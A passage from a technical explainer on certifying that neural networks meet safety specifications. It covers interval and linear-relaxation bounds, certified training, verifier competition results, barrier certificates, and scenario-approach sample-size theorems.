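and trains until U(θ) ≤ 0. At that point h(θ, x) ≤ 0 for every x in X, which proves the specification. U only has to be differentiable in θ (almost everywhere is enough), so that the designer can add max(0, U(θ)) to the ordinary loss. Kong and colleagues train certificates for noisy systems on the same principle.

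### Interval bounds

The sound bound that takes the least computation comes from interval arithmetic, also known as interval bound propagation, which passes a whole box of inputs through the network one layer at a time. If the inputs to a linear layer lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, its outputs lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This applies to each unit separately the formula that gave the exact maximum for the linear controller. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the new interval. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art methods for training provably robust classifiers have this calculation at their core.

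In the controller with the spike, the four units that compute the absolute values never go below zero, so the input to the outer ReLU is at most 1 and the commanded acceleration is at most −2 + 4 = +2 m/s². One pass through the network therefore gives the height of a spike that a thousand random starts would miss about 99% of the time. The bound also has a useful gradient. If c is the weight that multiplies the spike, the bound on the output is c − 2, and lowering c from 4 to 1 brings it to −1, so the controller brakes hard enough everywhere.

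In that case the bound is exact, but usually it is too high. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for x in [0, 2].

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x) in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 1], and subtracting the second interval from the first gives [−1, 2]. The upper bound of 2 would require x to be 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same x. Interval arithmetic ignores such dependencies, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out.

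Splitting the box into smaller cells tightens the bound. On a cell [a, a + s] between 1 and 2, the first unit is at most a + s and the second is at least a − 1, so the upper bound on f is 1 + s. Proving f ≤ 1.2 on [1, 2] therefore requires cells no wider than 0.2, so it takes five. The first can extend down to 0, because the bound on [0, 1.2] is also 1.2, so five cells cover all of [0, 2].

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Let g be the average of f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), which equals 1 wherever every input is between 1 and 2. On a box-shaped cell inside that region, the interval bound on g is 1 plus the average side length. Proving g ≤ 1.2 therefore requires cells whose sides average at most 0.2. Such a cell has a volume of at most 0.2ⁿ, so covering the region takes at least 5ⁿ of them. That is 25 cells for two inputs, 3,125 for five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, and a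 548-digit number for 784 pixels.

### Why loose bounds can still work

On [0, 2], the function f can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and interval arithmetic on this form gives exactly [0, 1] without any splitting. The bound therefore depends on how the parameters represent the function, so training that penalises the bound also favours representations that are easy to bound. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Baader and colleagues that networks certified with interval analysis are universal approximators. Gradient descent may not find such a network, though, and the same review cites later work on fundamental limits of interval certification.

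Training on a loose bound can also rule out networks that satisfy the specification. Suppose f(x) = a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(x − 1), with a and b positive and trainable, and the specification is f ≤ 1.2 on [0, 2]. The choice a = b = 1 satisfies it. But the interval bound is 2a regardless of b, so without splitting, training has to reduce a to 0.6. This lowers the output at x = 1 from 1 to 0.6, even though the specification allows values up to 1.2.

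### Linear relaxations

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit depends on the network's input x. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the unit may be on or off. Its output is then at most u(z − l)/(u − l), and at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Replacing each such unit with one of these lines gives a linear function of x that bounds the network's output, and the box formula gives that function's exact maximum.

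In the example, the first unit is always on, so it equals x. For the second, ReLU(x − 1) ≥ α(x − 1), and therefore

f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1) = α + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α.

With α = 0 the upper bound is 2, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 1 it is exactly 1, which is enough to prove f ≤ 1.2 with a single cell. The bound therefore depends on the slope, which the verifier α,β-CROWN chooses by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

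Tighter bounds do not always give better training, as Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2022. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that interval arithmetic remains the usual choice for training because it is easier to optimise, while verifiers use tighter bounds.

A small change to the example shows how a bound can jump during training. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − t), again on [0, 2], with t trainable. A common rule sets α = 1 if the interval of z extends further above zero than below, and α = 0 otherwise. This rule gives an upper bound of about 1 for t just under 1, and 2 for t just over 1. A tiny parameter update can therefore double the bound, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. The interval bound is 2 for every t, so it is looser when t is below 1 but has no jump. Optimising the slopes would remove the jump here, but would add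 another optimisation to every training step. The question is not settled, since networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions and researchers are working on making them easier to train.

### Certified training in practice

Most current methods compromise. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a mixture of the interval-bound loss and the adversarial loss. This restricts the network less than the interval-bound loss alone, but a low value of the mixture no longer proves that the constraint holds at every point, so a verifier has to prove it after training.

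The leading verifiers use branch-and-bound. They compute a bound, and if it is too loose, they split the problem in two, either by dividing the input region or by treating one ReLU as on in one half and off in the other. They keep splitting until they have proved the constraint on every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. In the example above, splitting at x = 1 makes f linear on each piece, so the linear bounds are exact.

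Ladner and colleagues include results for six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN then checked each network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and permitted pixel change | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Proved correct and robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
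| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

*Results from Ladner and colleagues.*

At 2/255 the wide network looks less robust than the narrower one, but the verifier left some cases undecided, and these could reverse the order. The wide network may be robust on up to 74.6% of the images and the narrower one on up to 72.6%. The robustness we can claim therefore depends on the verifier as well as the training.

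At 8/255, timeouts hardly matter, and training a network to be provably robust clearly lowers its accuracy. The better network is robust on at most 36.8% of the images, whereas the best adversarially trained models in *VanillaBench* classify 64% correctly under attack. The architectures differ and the 64% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, but the gap is large. The certified network also makes many more mistakes on clean images.

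Each of these proofs covers the neighbourhood of one test image, so for other images the certified accuracy is only a statistical estimate.

### Training on a bound over the whole state space

A certificate function must satisfy its conditions throughout whole regions, not only near data points, so Kranzlmüller and colleagues train barrier certificates with a loss that covers those regions completely. They use zonotopes, which are sets of the form c + Gβ with every entry of β between −1 and 1. Two units can share an entry of β, so a zonotope retains some of the dependence between units that interval arithmetic loses. On the example function f, a standard zonotope bound gives [0, 1.5].

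The loss has one term for each of the three barrier conditions. The first term is positive if the barrier's lower bound over the unsafe states isn't above a small margin, and the second is positive if its upper bound over the starting states is above zero. For the third, the algorithm must locate the zeros of the barrier again in each training step. It repeatedly splits the state space and discards the parts that provably contain no zero. It then encloses the rest in zonotopes and bounds the rate at which the barrier changes along the system's motion on each one. If the total loss reaches zero, the system is safe and no separate verification is needed.

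The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded less often on some of them.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers in the set-based barrier | Set-based training | FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo 4D | 4 | none | 0.5 s, 100% | 9.9 s, 100% |
| Peruffo 8D | 8 | none | 1.0 s, 100% | 47.7 s, 80% |
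| Ratschan 9D | 9 | none | 1.1 s, 100% | 1.6 s, 100% |
| Lyapunov | 3 | one, with 8 units | 2.1 s, 100% | 0.5 s, 100% |
| Darboux | 2 | one, with 8 units | 5.2 s, 100% | 5.7 s, 90% |
| Exponential | 2 | two, with 5 units each | 19.0 s, 100% | 0.1 s, 100% |

*Mean times and success rates over ten runs, from Kranzlmüller and colleagues.*

In every benchmark with more than three state variables, the barrier had no hidden layer and was therefore a linear function, so the scaling is less impressive than the number of variables suggests. Hidden layers also made training less reliable on Peruffo 4D, where the linear barrier succeeded in every run but networks with two hidden layers succeeded in only 30–50% of runs, depending on how finely the algorithm split the state space. On the Exponential benchmark, where the linear barrier never worked, success with two hidden layers ranged from 0 to 90% across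 the same splitting settings. The 100% success rate therefore depends on settings chosen for each benchmark.

### The loop of learner and verifier

FOSSIL uses counterexample-guided training, a form of the cutting-set method in which a learner trains the network on the stored points and a verifier does an exact search for violations. If the loop stops with a proof, the specification holds throughout X, even if the learner is crude.

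But the loop may never stop. There may be no network with the chosen architecture that satisfies the specification, or the learner may fail to find one that fits even the finite set. The verifier may run out of time. Even if both programs succeed in every round, new violations can keep appearing elsewhere. Chung and Kousik call this the "whack-a-mole" problem in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025).

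With the spike, the verifier might return the tip, at 5.05 m and 20.05 m/s. The learner could fix this one point with a very narrow dent and leave the constraint violated across the rest of the diamond. The next counterexample would then be right beside the first, and the same thing could happen again.

A limit on the network's slope prevents an endless sequence of this kind. Suppose the learner always achieves a margin of 0.5 m/s² at the stored points, and the output changes by at most 1 m/s² per unit of the larger of the two input changes. Every new counterexample must then differ from each stored point by more than 0.5 in at least one coordinate. The rectangle has room for at most 21 × 51 = 1,071 such points, so the loop must end. In practice it often ends much sooner. FOSSIL needed an average of 17.4 rounds for Peruffo 8D and one round for each of the Ratschan systems, though a single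 round can take up to 1,000 passes of training.

Chung and Kousik compute a training gradient from the whole set of violations instead of from single points. They use hybrid zonotopes, which add on/off variables to ordinary zonotopes so they can represent the exact output set of a ReLU network, even when the input set isn't convex. The method computes how far the input set can shrink before its outputs no longer touch the unsafe region. If the input set must be enlarged before its outputs touch that region, the original set is safe.

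An exact answer requires solving a mixed-integer linear program. The solution often doesn't change when θ changes slightly, so its gradient is useless. Training therefore uses a relaxed version in which the on/off variables can take intermediate values, and solves the exact program every five iterations to check whether the network is already safe.

For networks with two inputs and two outputs, training this way took 0.08 seconds with 10 hidden units and 48 seconds with 240. An earlier method from the same group needed 27 minutes with 20 hidden units and timed out with 30. At 240 units, computing the gradient took almost 98% of the training time, while the exact check took only 0.3 seconds. The experiment used only the safety loss in training, so it doesn't show how well such a network could still fit its data.

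The same method also trained a controller that keeps a simple moving object inside a non-convex region of positions and speeds forever. Training took 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds, but the controller had only three hidden units, and the outcome was very sensitive to the learning rate and other settings. In another test, a planner learned to steer a drifting car around obstacles. The proof there applies to a neural model of the car plus an error allowance, which Chung and Kousik estimated from sampled trajectories, so it still depends on an assumption about finitely many samples.

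### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
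| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Lyapunov stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

*From Ladner and colleagues.*

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 problems concern small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. The safety certificates are far smaller, but the verifier has to cover their entire state space, which is feasible partly because there are at most six state variables. Training also affects difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 problems drawn from the MTL-IBP networks, a set in which hard problems were deliberately overrepresented.

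Some ACAS Xu problems originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 within about two minutes each. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108 problems and came second overall.

A proof is also unreliable if the program that produces it has errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, which gave one, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network uses rounded arithmetic, so a result very close to the limit may not hold for that network. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

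### Satisfying the constraint by construction

For some specifications none of this is necessary, because the architecture can rule out violations. The braking controller could compute

f_θ(d, v) = −1 − ReLU(g_θ(d, v)),

where g_θ is any network. It then brakes with at least 1 m/s² for every θ, including the random parameters it starts with. A drone controller whose output must stay between 0.184 and 0.19 could end with 0.184 + 0.006·σ(g_θ(x)), where σ is a smooth function with values between 0 and 1.

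Rules that apply only in part of the input space are harder to enforce. In *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020) build one predictor for each possible combination of rules and output a weighted average of their predictions. As the input approaches the region where a rule applies, the weights of all predictors that might break that rule go to zero. Inside the region, only predictors that obey the rule contribute, and their average obeys it too if the set of permitted outputs is convex. With c rules, up to 2ᶜ predictors may be needed, though many combinations never occur in practice.

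On a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance task, an ordinary network gave an unsafe advisory for 0.20–0.22% of inputs, while the constrained network gave none. Accuracy changed little, falling from 96.87% to 96.69% on one dataset and rising from 93.89% to 94.78% on the other.

The rule in this task, that an unsafe advisory must not have the highest score, does not meet the convexity condition. If the first of three advisories is unsafe, the scores (1, 2, −2) and (1, −2, 2) both satisfy the rule, but their average, (1, 0, 0), violates it. Mell and colleagues therefore had to enforce a stricter, convex version.

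Constraints that link the outputs at different inputs are harder still to guarantee, though some have a simple solution. For instance, a ReLU network's output can never decrease when an input increases if its weights are all nonnegative, whatever its biases. But a barrier certificate must decrease along the system's motion wherever it equals zero, and this depends on the system's dynamics as well as on the network. An output layer that clips or averages values can't enforce that condition, so the designer still needs a sound bound or a verifier.

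## What does satisfying finitely many random constraints guarantee?

If no sound bound is tight enough and no verifier finishes in time, a designer can draw inputs at random and require h ≤ 0 at each of them. For convex programs, a 2008 theorem gives the number of inputs needed for a given violation level and confidence.

### The theorem

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, study scenario programs in which the objective and the constraints are convex in the decision variables. Let d be the number of these variables, which for a trained model is the number of trained parameters. (In the braking example, d was the distance to the obstacle.) If the program has a unique solution θ_N for every possible sample, then

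P(V(θ_N) > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. If this probability is at most β, the designer can claim V(θ_N) ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β.

Suppose a million designers each draw their own 4,764 scenarios and solve the same program with ten variables. On average, fewer than one of them will get a solution that violates more than 1% of new scenarios, which corresponds to β = 10⁻⁶. The other designers' solutions may still fail on up to 1% of new scenarios, which corresponds to ε = 0.01. Designers can't tell from their own sample whether their solution exceeds the 1% limit.

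As in Calafiore and Campi's earlier bound, P doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so independent draws from P are enough to apply the bound. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021) illustrate this by simulation in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach*. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 100 random points in the plane, fitted the thinnest sloping strip that contained them all (a problem with three variables), and recorded the probability that a new point falls outside the strip. They then repeated the trials with a very different distribution of points. The strips were much thinner, but the violation probabilities followed the same curve as before, with a mean of 3/101 and a 0.08% chance of exceeding 0.11.

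The independence assumption is restrictive. Sensor readings taken a tenth of a second apart on one drive are nearly identical, so 10,000 of them may carry only as much information as a few dozen independent scenarios. Campi and colleagues suggest some remedies, such as cutting a long recording into independent episodes, and describe dependent data as an open problem.

### The proof for one parameter

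Let g be any fixed network, however complicated, and let the controller's output be g(x) − θ, where θ is the only trainable number. The braking specification, g(x) − θ + 1 ≤ 0, becomes θ ≥ y for every x in X, where y = g(x) + 1. The designer wants the smallest such θ, so that the vehicle doesn't brake harder than it has to. With N sampled inputs, the solution θ_N is the largest of y₁, …, y_N, and it violates a new scenario exactly when the new y is larger than all of them.

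Let q be the smallest number for which P(y > q) ≤ ε. If θ_N ≥ q, then V(θ_N) = P(y > θ_N) ≤ ε. So V(θ_N) can exceed ε only if all N sampled values lie below q.

Since q is the smallest number for which P(y > q) ≤ ε, P(y > t) > ε for every t < q. Letting t rise towards q gives P(y ≥ q) ≥ ε. A single value therefore lies below q with probability at most 1 − ε, and N independent values all lie below q with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. This is the theorem for d = 1. If y has a continuous distribution, P(y < q) is exactly 1 − ε and the bound is an equality.

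With 1,000 samples, the probability that V(θ_N) exceeds 0.01 is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004. The probability that it exceeds 0.001 is at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, which is a very weak guarantee.

Now let g be the controller with the spike and P the uniform distribution. There is an 88% chance that 10,000 samples all miss the spike. In that case every yᵢ is −1, so θ_N = −1, and the controller commands −1 m/s² almost everywhere and +3 m/s² at the tip of the spike. The theorem gives V(θ_N) ≤ 0.0014 at β = 10⁻⁶, which is correct, since the true value is about 0.000013. But optimisation has made the spike worse, because it raised the whole output by 1 m/s² to remove the spare braking at the sampled points.

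### Support constraints

With one parameter, a single scenario determines the solution. In 2005, Calafiore and Campi introduced the general concept of a support constraint, a sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution. A convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios it contains.

The reason is a fact of geometry called Helly's theorem. If finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d + 1 of them (or fewer) already have none in common. Let J* be the optimal value of the scenario program, and consider these N + 1 convex sets:

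- for each scenario, the set of θ that satisfies it;
- the set of θ with J(θ) < J*.

The scenario sets and the set where J(θ) < J* have no common point, because no θ that satisfies every scenario has a value below J*. By Helly's theorem, some d + 1 of these sets therefore have no common point. They must include the set where J(θ) < J*, since all the scenario sets contain θ_N. The other d sets come from scenarios, and those d scenarios alone rule out any value below J*. Removing any other scenario therefore does not change the solution.

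This already bounds the average violation probability. If one more scenario is drawn after solving, adding it to the program changes the solution if and only if θ_N violates it. So θ_N violates the new scenario exactly when that scenario is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1 scenarios. At most d of them can be support constraints, and because the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be one. The probability that θ_N violates the new scenario is therefore at most d/(N + 1), which is 0.21% for ten variables and 4,764 samples.

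### From the average to the full bound

A small average doesn't rule out an occasional bad solution, so the confidence statement needs more work. A crude version takes only a few lines. Choose any d of the N scenarios and solve the program with those alone. If the solution has a violation probability above ε, it satisfies all of the other N − d scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d). The full solution θ_N must come from at least one of the C(N, d) possible choices. Adding up the probabilities gives

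P(V(θ_N) > ε) ≤ C(N, d) (1 − ε)^(N−d),

which is the bound that Calafiore and Campi published in 2006.

Adding up so many probabilities makes the bound very loose. For a strip fitted to 1,650 points with ε = 0.01, it is 48.4, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1. The 2008 theorem gives a bound of 0.00001.

Campi and Garatti got the better bound by first looking at fully supported problems, in which the number of support constraints is always exactly d (leaving aside events of probability zero). Then exactly one choice of d scenarios produces the full solution. Let α be the violation probability of the solution to the first d scenarios alone. With m scenarios in total, these d are the support constraints exactly when their solution satisfies the other m − d, which happens with probability E[(1 − α)^(m−d)]. All C(m, d) choices are equally likely to be the right one, and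 their probabilities must add up to one:

C(m, d) · E[(1 − α)^(m−d)] = 1 for every m ≥ d.

Only one distribution of α satisfies all these equations, namely P(α ≤ a) = a^d, whatever the problem and whatever P is. Its density is d·α^(d−1), so with N scenarios

P(V(θ_N) > ε) = C(N, d) ∫ (1 − α)^(N−d) · d · α^(d−1) dα, with α running from ε to 1.

Repeated integration by parts turns this integral into the binomial sum in the theorem. For d = 1 it equals (1 − ε)^N, as before.

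For problems with fewer support constraints, Campi and Garatti replace the solution θ_N with a ball centred on it and grow the ball until it touches d constraints. A new scenario that excludes θ_N also excludes part of the ball, so the ball's violation probability is at least that of θ_N. If the ball has d support constraints, the argument above applies to it. In some problems it doesn't, because several constraints touch the ball at once. Campi and Garatti then shift each constraint by a small random amount, apply the result and let the shifts go to zero.

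### For which problems is the bound exact?

The bound is exact for every fully supported problem, so improving it requires further assumptions about the problem. Fitting the thinnest strip around random points is fully supported if the points' distribution has a density, since three points always determine the strip. Finding the smallest disk around the points also takes three variables, but two points at opposite ends of a diameter can determine the disk, so the theorem gives only an upper bound in that case.

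The general bound can be far above the actual average violation probability when there are many variables. In one example from Campi and colleagues, each scenario is a list of 400 numbers, and the program sets an upper limit for each position, as low as possible while covering 1,000 such lists. If the numbers are unrelated, many different scenarios each fix a few of the limits. If they all rise and fall together, one scenario fixes all 400, and the average violation probability is 1/1,001 instead of the 400/1,001 that the general bound allows. Later results, including those in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi), use this by computing ε after solving, from the number of scenarios that determined the solution.

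The theorem also assumes that every possible sample leaves the program solvable. This can fail for a specification, because the chosen class of controllers may be unable to satisfy all the sampled constraints. Campi and Garatti stated without a full proof that the same bound covers this case if one counts only the samples for which a solution exists. Calafiore's *Random Convex Programs* (2010) gives a counterexample with one variable. Half of all scenarios require θ ≥ 1 and the other half require −2 ≤ θ ≤ −1. Two draws contradict each other with probability 0.5. If they agree, a solution exists, but it violates half of all new scenarios. The probability of obtaining a solution with V above 0.4 is therefore 0.5, which exceeds the claimed bound of 0.6² = 0.36.

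Calafiore corrects the bound by replacing d with d + 1, because an infeasible convex program can have d + 1 support constraints. This raises the bound to 0.84 in the counterexample, but makes little difference with ten or more parameters.

### How many samples are enough?

To find N, one can increase it until the binomial sum falls to β, which a computer does instantly. A formula makes it easier to see what drives the number. Let s = d − 1. By Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on binomial probabilities, the sum is at most

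exp(−(Nε − s)² / (2Nε)) whenever Nε ≥ s.

This is at most β if (Nε − s)²/(2Nε) ≥ ln(1/β). Expanding the square gives Nε/2 − s + s²/(2Nε), which is at least Nε/2 − s. It is therefore enough that Nε/2 − s ≥ ln(1/β), or

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d − 1).

This is Calafiore's formula for programs that are always feasible. Replacing d − 1 with d also covers those that are not:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, the formula gives 200 × (13.82 + 10), or 4,764 samples after rounding up. The table varies one quantity at a time.

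| ε | β | d | N from the formula | Smallest N for which the sum is at most β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 4,764 | 3,260 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹² | 10 | 7,527 | 5,008 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 47,632 | 32,699 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 22,764 | 15,464 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 200,002,764 | about 100.5 million |

*The last column assumes that every sample leaves the program feasible.*

Calafiore notes that raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples, because β appears only inside a logarithm. By the formula, making a wrong claim a million times less likely takes 58% more samples. Lowering the violation level ε increases the sample count much faster, since N is proportional to 1/ε. Reducing ε to one in a million would take about 48 million samples, even with only ten parameters.

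The number of samples needed does not depend on the dimension of the input x. A specification over 784 pixels needs no more samples than one over distance and speed, whereas splitting the input region in the earlier example took at least 5ⁿ cells for n inputs. This is the main attraction of the scenario approach for high-dimensional inputs. It is possible because the guarantee is weaker and allows violations anywhere, as long as their total probability is small.

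The number of trained parameters, d, replaces the input dimension in the formula. With a million parameters, the formula requires about 200 million samples, even if the training problem were convex. Finding the exact N would halve this number but can't reduce it much further, because the average violation probability of a fully supported problem is d/(N + 1), and keeping that below 1% takes almost 100 million samples. With only a million samples, the average would be 0.999999, so a solution that satisfies every sampled scenario would violate almost all the others.

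### Sampling and discarding

One extreme scenario can make the optimal value much worse. In Calafiore and Campi's one-in-a-million example, a single unlucky draw raises the optimum from zero to a million. Dropping that draw brings the optimum back to zero, but the guarantee must then account for the designer choosing what to drop after seeing the data.

Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, and Calafiore independently worked out how much to allow. Suppose the designer drops k of the N constraints and the final solution violates all k of them. Then

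P(V > ε) ≤ C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to k + d − 1.

The sum has k more terms, and the factor in front of it also grows with k. When k = 0, the formula reduces to the one in the original theorem.

| Constraints dropped | Samples needed | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,134 | 0% |
| 10 | 5,980 | 0.17% |
| 50 | 13,370 | 0.37% |
| 100 | 21,060 | 0.47% |
| 200 | 34,974 | 0.57% |

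*Sample sizes from Calafiore for ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁹ and five variables, in a program that is always feasible.*

If the number of samples is fixed, dropping constraints increases the ε that the designer can claim. With 10,000 samples and the same β, ε is about 0.3% after dropping no constraints, 1% after dropping 30 and 10% after dropping 735.

*Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* (2008) stresses that the bound holds for any method of choosing which constraints to drop, though Calafiore's version requires that the choice not depend on the order of the samples. A greedy method repeatedly drops whichever constraint improves the objective most and solves the program again. Only support constraints are worth trying, so dropping 30 constraints with five variables typically requires solving the program about 151 times. A quicker method, which always drops the constraint with the largest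 dual multiplier, requires solving it only 31 times. Trying every set of 30 out of 10,000 would require solving it more than 10⁸⁷ times, but the best possible choice has a theoretical advantage, because with suitable N and k its objective value comes as close as desired to the optimum of the chance-constrained program.

For a safety specification, every dropped constraint corresponds to an input at which the designer knows the finished controller fails. This may be acceptable if the sample contains faulty measurements. Otherwise, dropping constraints means accepting known violations to improve the objective. Calafiore notes that designers who use scenarios to approximate a robust program usually drop nothing.

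### Software

Until recently, designers had to program these calculations themselves. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source toolbox that runs in Python or through a web page. It handles linear and quadratic programs, as well as semidefinite programs, whose constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues, or no positive ones.

The user supplies the scenarios, the constraints and β. Scen-Opt solves the program and identifies the constraints with nonzero dual multipliers. It then solves again with only those constraints to check that they reproduce the optimal value, and removes any that are unnecessary. It computes an upper bound on the violation probability from the number of constraints that remain. Because this bound is computed after solving, it can be much lower than the one based on d. The user can also allow violations with a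 penalty instead of discarding constraints, in which case every violated scenario counts towards the number that determines the bound.

One of the toolbox's examples is to find a quadratic Lyapunov function, defined by three numbers, that certifies the stability of a damped oscillator whose stiffness and damping depend on an uncertain parameter. Each sampled value of the parameter adds a matrix inequality that is linear in the three numbers, so the problem is convex. If a network with trainable hidden layers replaced the quadratic function, the problem would generally not be convex, and neither Scen-Opt's solvers nor the 2008 theorem would apply.

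## How can a network be trained so that the convex scenario theorem applies?

To meet the 2008 theorem's convexity requirement, a designer can train the network in the usual way, freeze its hidden layers, and solve a scenario program over the last layer alone.

### Freezing the hidden layers

The last layer of most networks is linear. If φ₁(x), …, φₘ(x) are the outputs of the last hidden layer, the network computes

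f_θ(x) = w₀ + w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

With the hidden layers fixed, each φⱼ(x) is just a number for any given input, so the output is linear in the weights. Suppose the braking controller has two frozen units, φ₁ = ReLU(v − 15) and φ₂ = ReLU(5 − d). At 3 m and 20 m/s they output 5 and 2, so the specification at that scenario reads

w₀ + 5w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ −1.

At 8 m and 10 m/s both units output zero, and the specification becomes w₀ ≤ −1. N scenarios give N linear inequalities in three unknowns. If J is also convex in the weights, as the mean squared error is, a standard solver finds the global optimum. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, Calafiore's formula requires 3,364 scenarios.

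Averaging two good controllers can produce a bad one if their hidden layers differ, as the example with the swapped units showed. If they share hidden layers, averaging the last-layer weights averages the outputs at every input, so the average of two safe controllers is safe. The output can still be a complicated function of x, which the scenario program allows.

Control engineers already used functions of this kind, with features chosen by hand instead of trained. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) fitted a contraction metric, which certifies that trajectories converge towards one another, to a system with six state variables. The metric's entries were polynomials with trainable coefficients, so the constraints were convex and the scenario bound applied. With 4,000 training trajectories, a separate test gave an upper bound of 5.85% on the typical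 failure probability.

Linearity also reduces the number of samples needed. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) first gives a bound based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns of satisfied and violated constraints a class of functions can produce. This bound requires (5/ε)(ln(4/β) + k ln(40/ε)) samples for VC dimension k, which is about 49,000 for k = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. For barrier functions that are linear in their parameters, the paper instead uses the scenario approach, which requires 4,764 samples for ten parameters with the same ε and β. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) relies on the same linearity and scenario formula.

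### Why the scenarios must be new

The theorem counts only the last-layer weights, which is valid only if the hidden layers don't depend on the scenarios. Suppose a designer draws 10,000 inputs and trains the hidden layers on them. In the worst case, training might produce a single feature φ that is 0 at each of those inputs and 1 almost everywhere else. (A ReLU network can do this with one narrow dent per input.) The controller is w₀ + w₁φ, with w₁ at most 4, and the objective rewards gentle braking. The scenario program on the same inputs returns w₀ = −1 and w₁ = 4. This controller satisfies every scenario but commands +3 m/s² almost everywhere. With two variables, the theorem would seem to guarantee a violation probability below 0.17% at β = 10⁻⁶, but the true probability is close to 100%.

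The theorem applies if the designer draws the scenarios independently of everything used to produce the hidden layers. Given those layers, the features are then fixed functions and the scenarios are independent draws, however the pre-training was done. Bad pre-training can make the program infeasible or its optimum poor, but it can't invalidate the bound.

If a program is infeasible, the designer may retrain the hidden layers and try again with new scenarios. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) treats each solve as a trial that succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. After ten trials, the chance that at least one of the claims is wrong is at most 10β, which is negligible if β is 10⁻⁹. This bound does not apply if the designer retrains on the scenarios that exposed the failure and then reuses them for the guarantee, because the hidden layers then depend on those scenarios.

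New scenarios take almost no effort to generate if the designer knows the system's equations and can evaluate the constraint at any state. If the equations are unknown, each scenario generally has to come from its own independent trajectory. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, therefore consider the approach mainly suitable for simulators.

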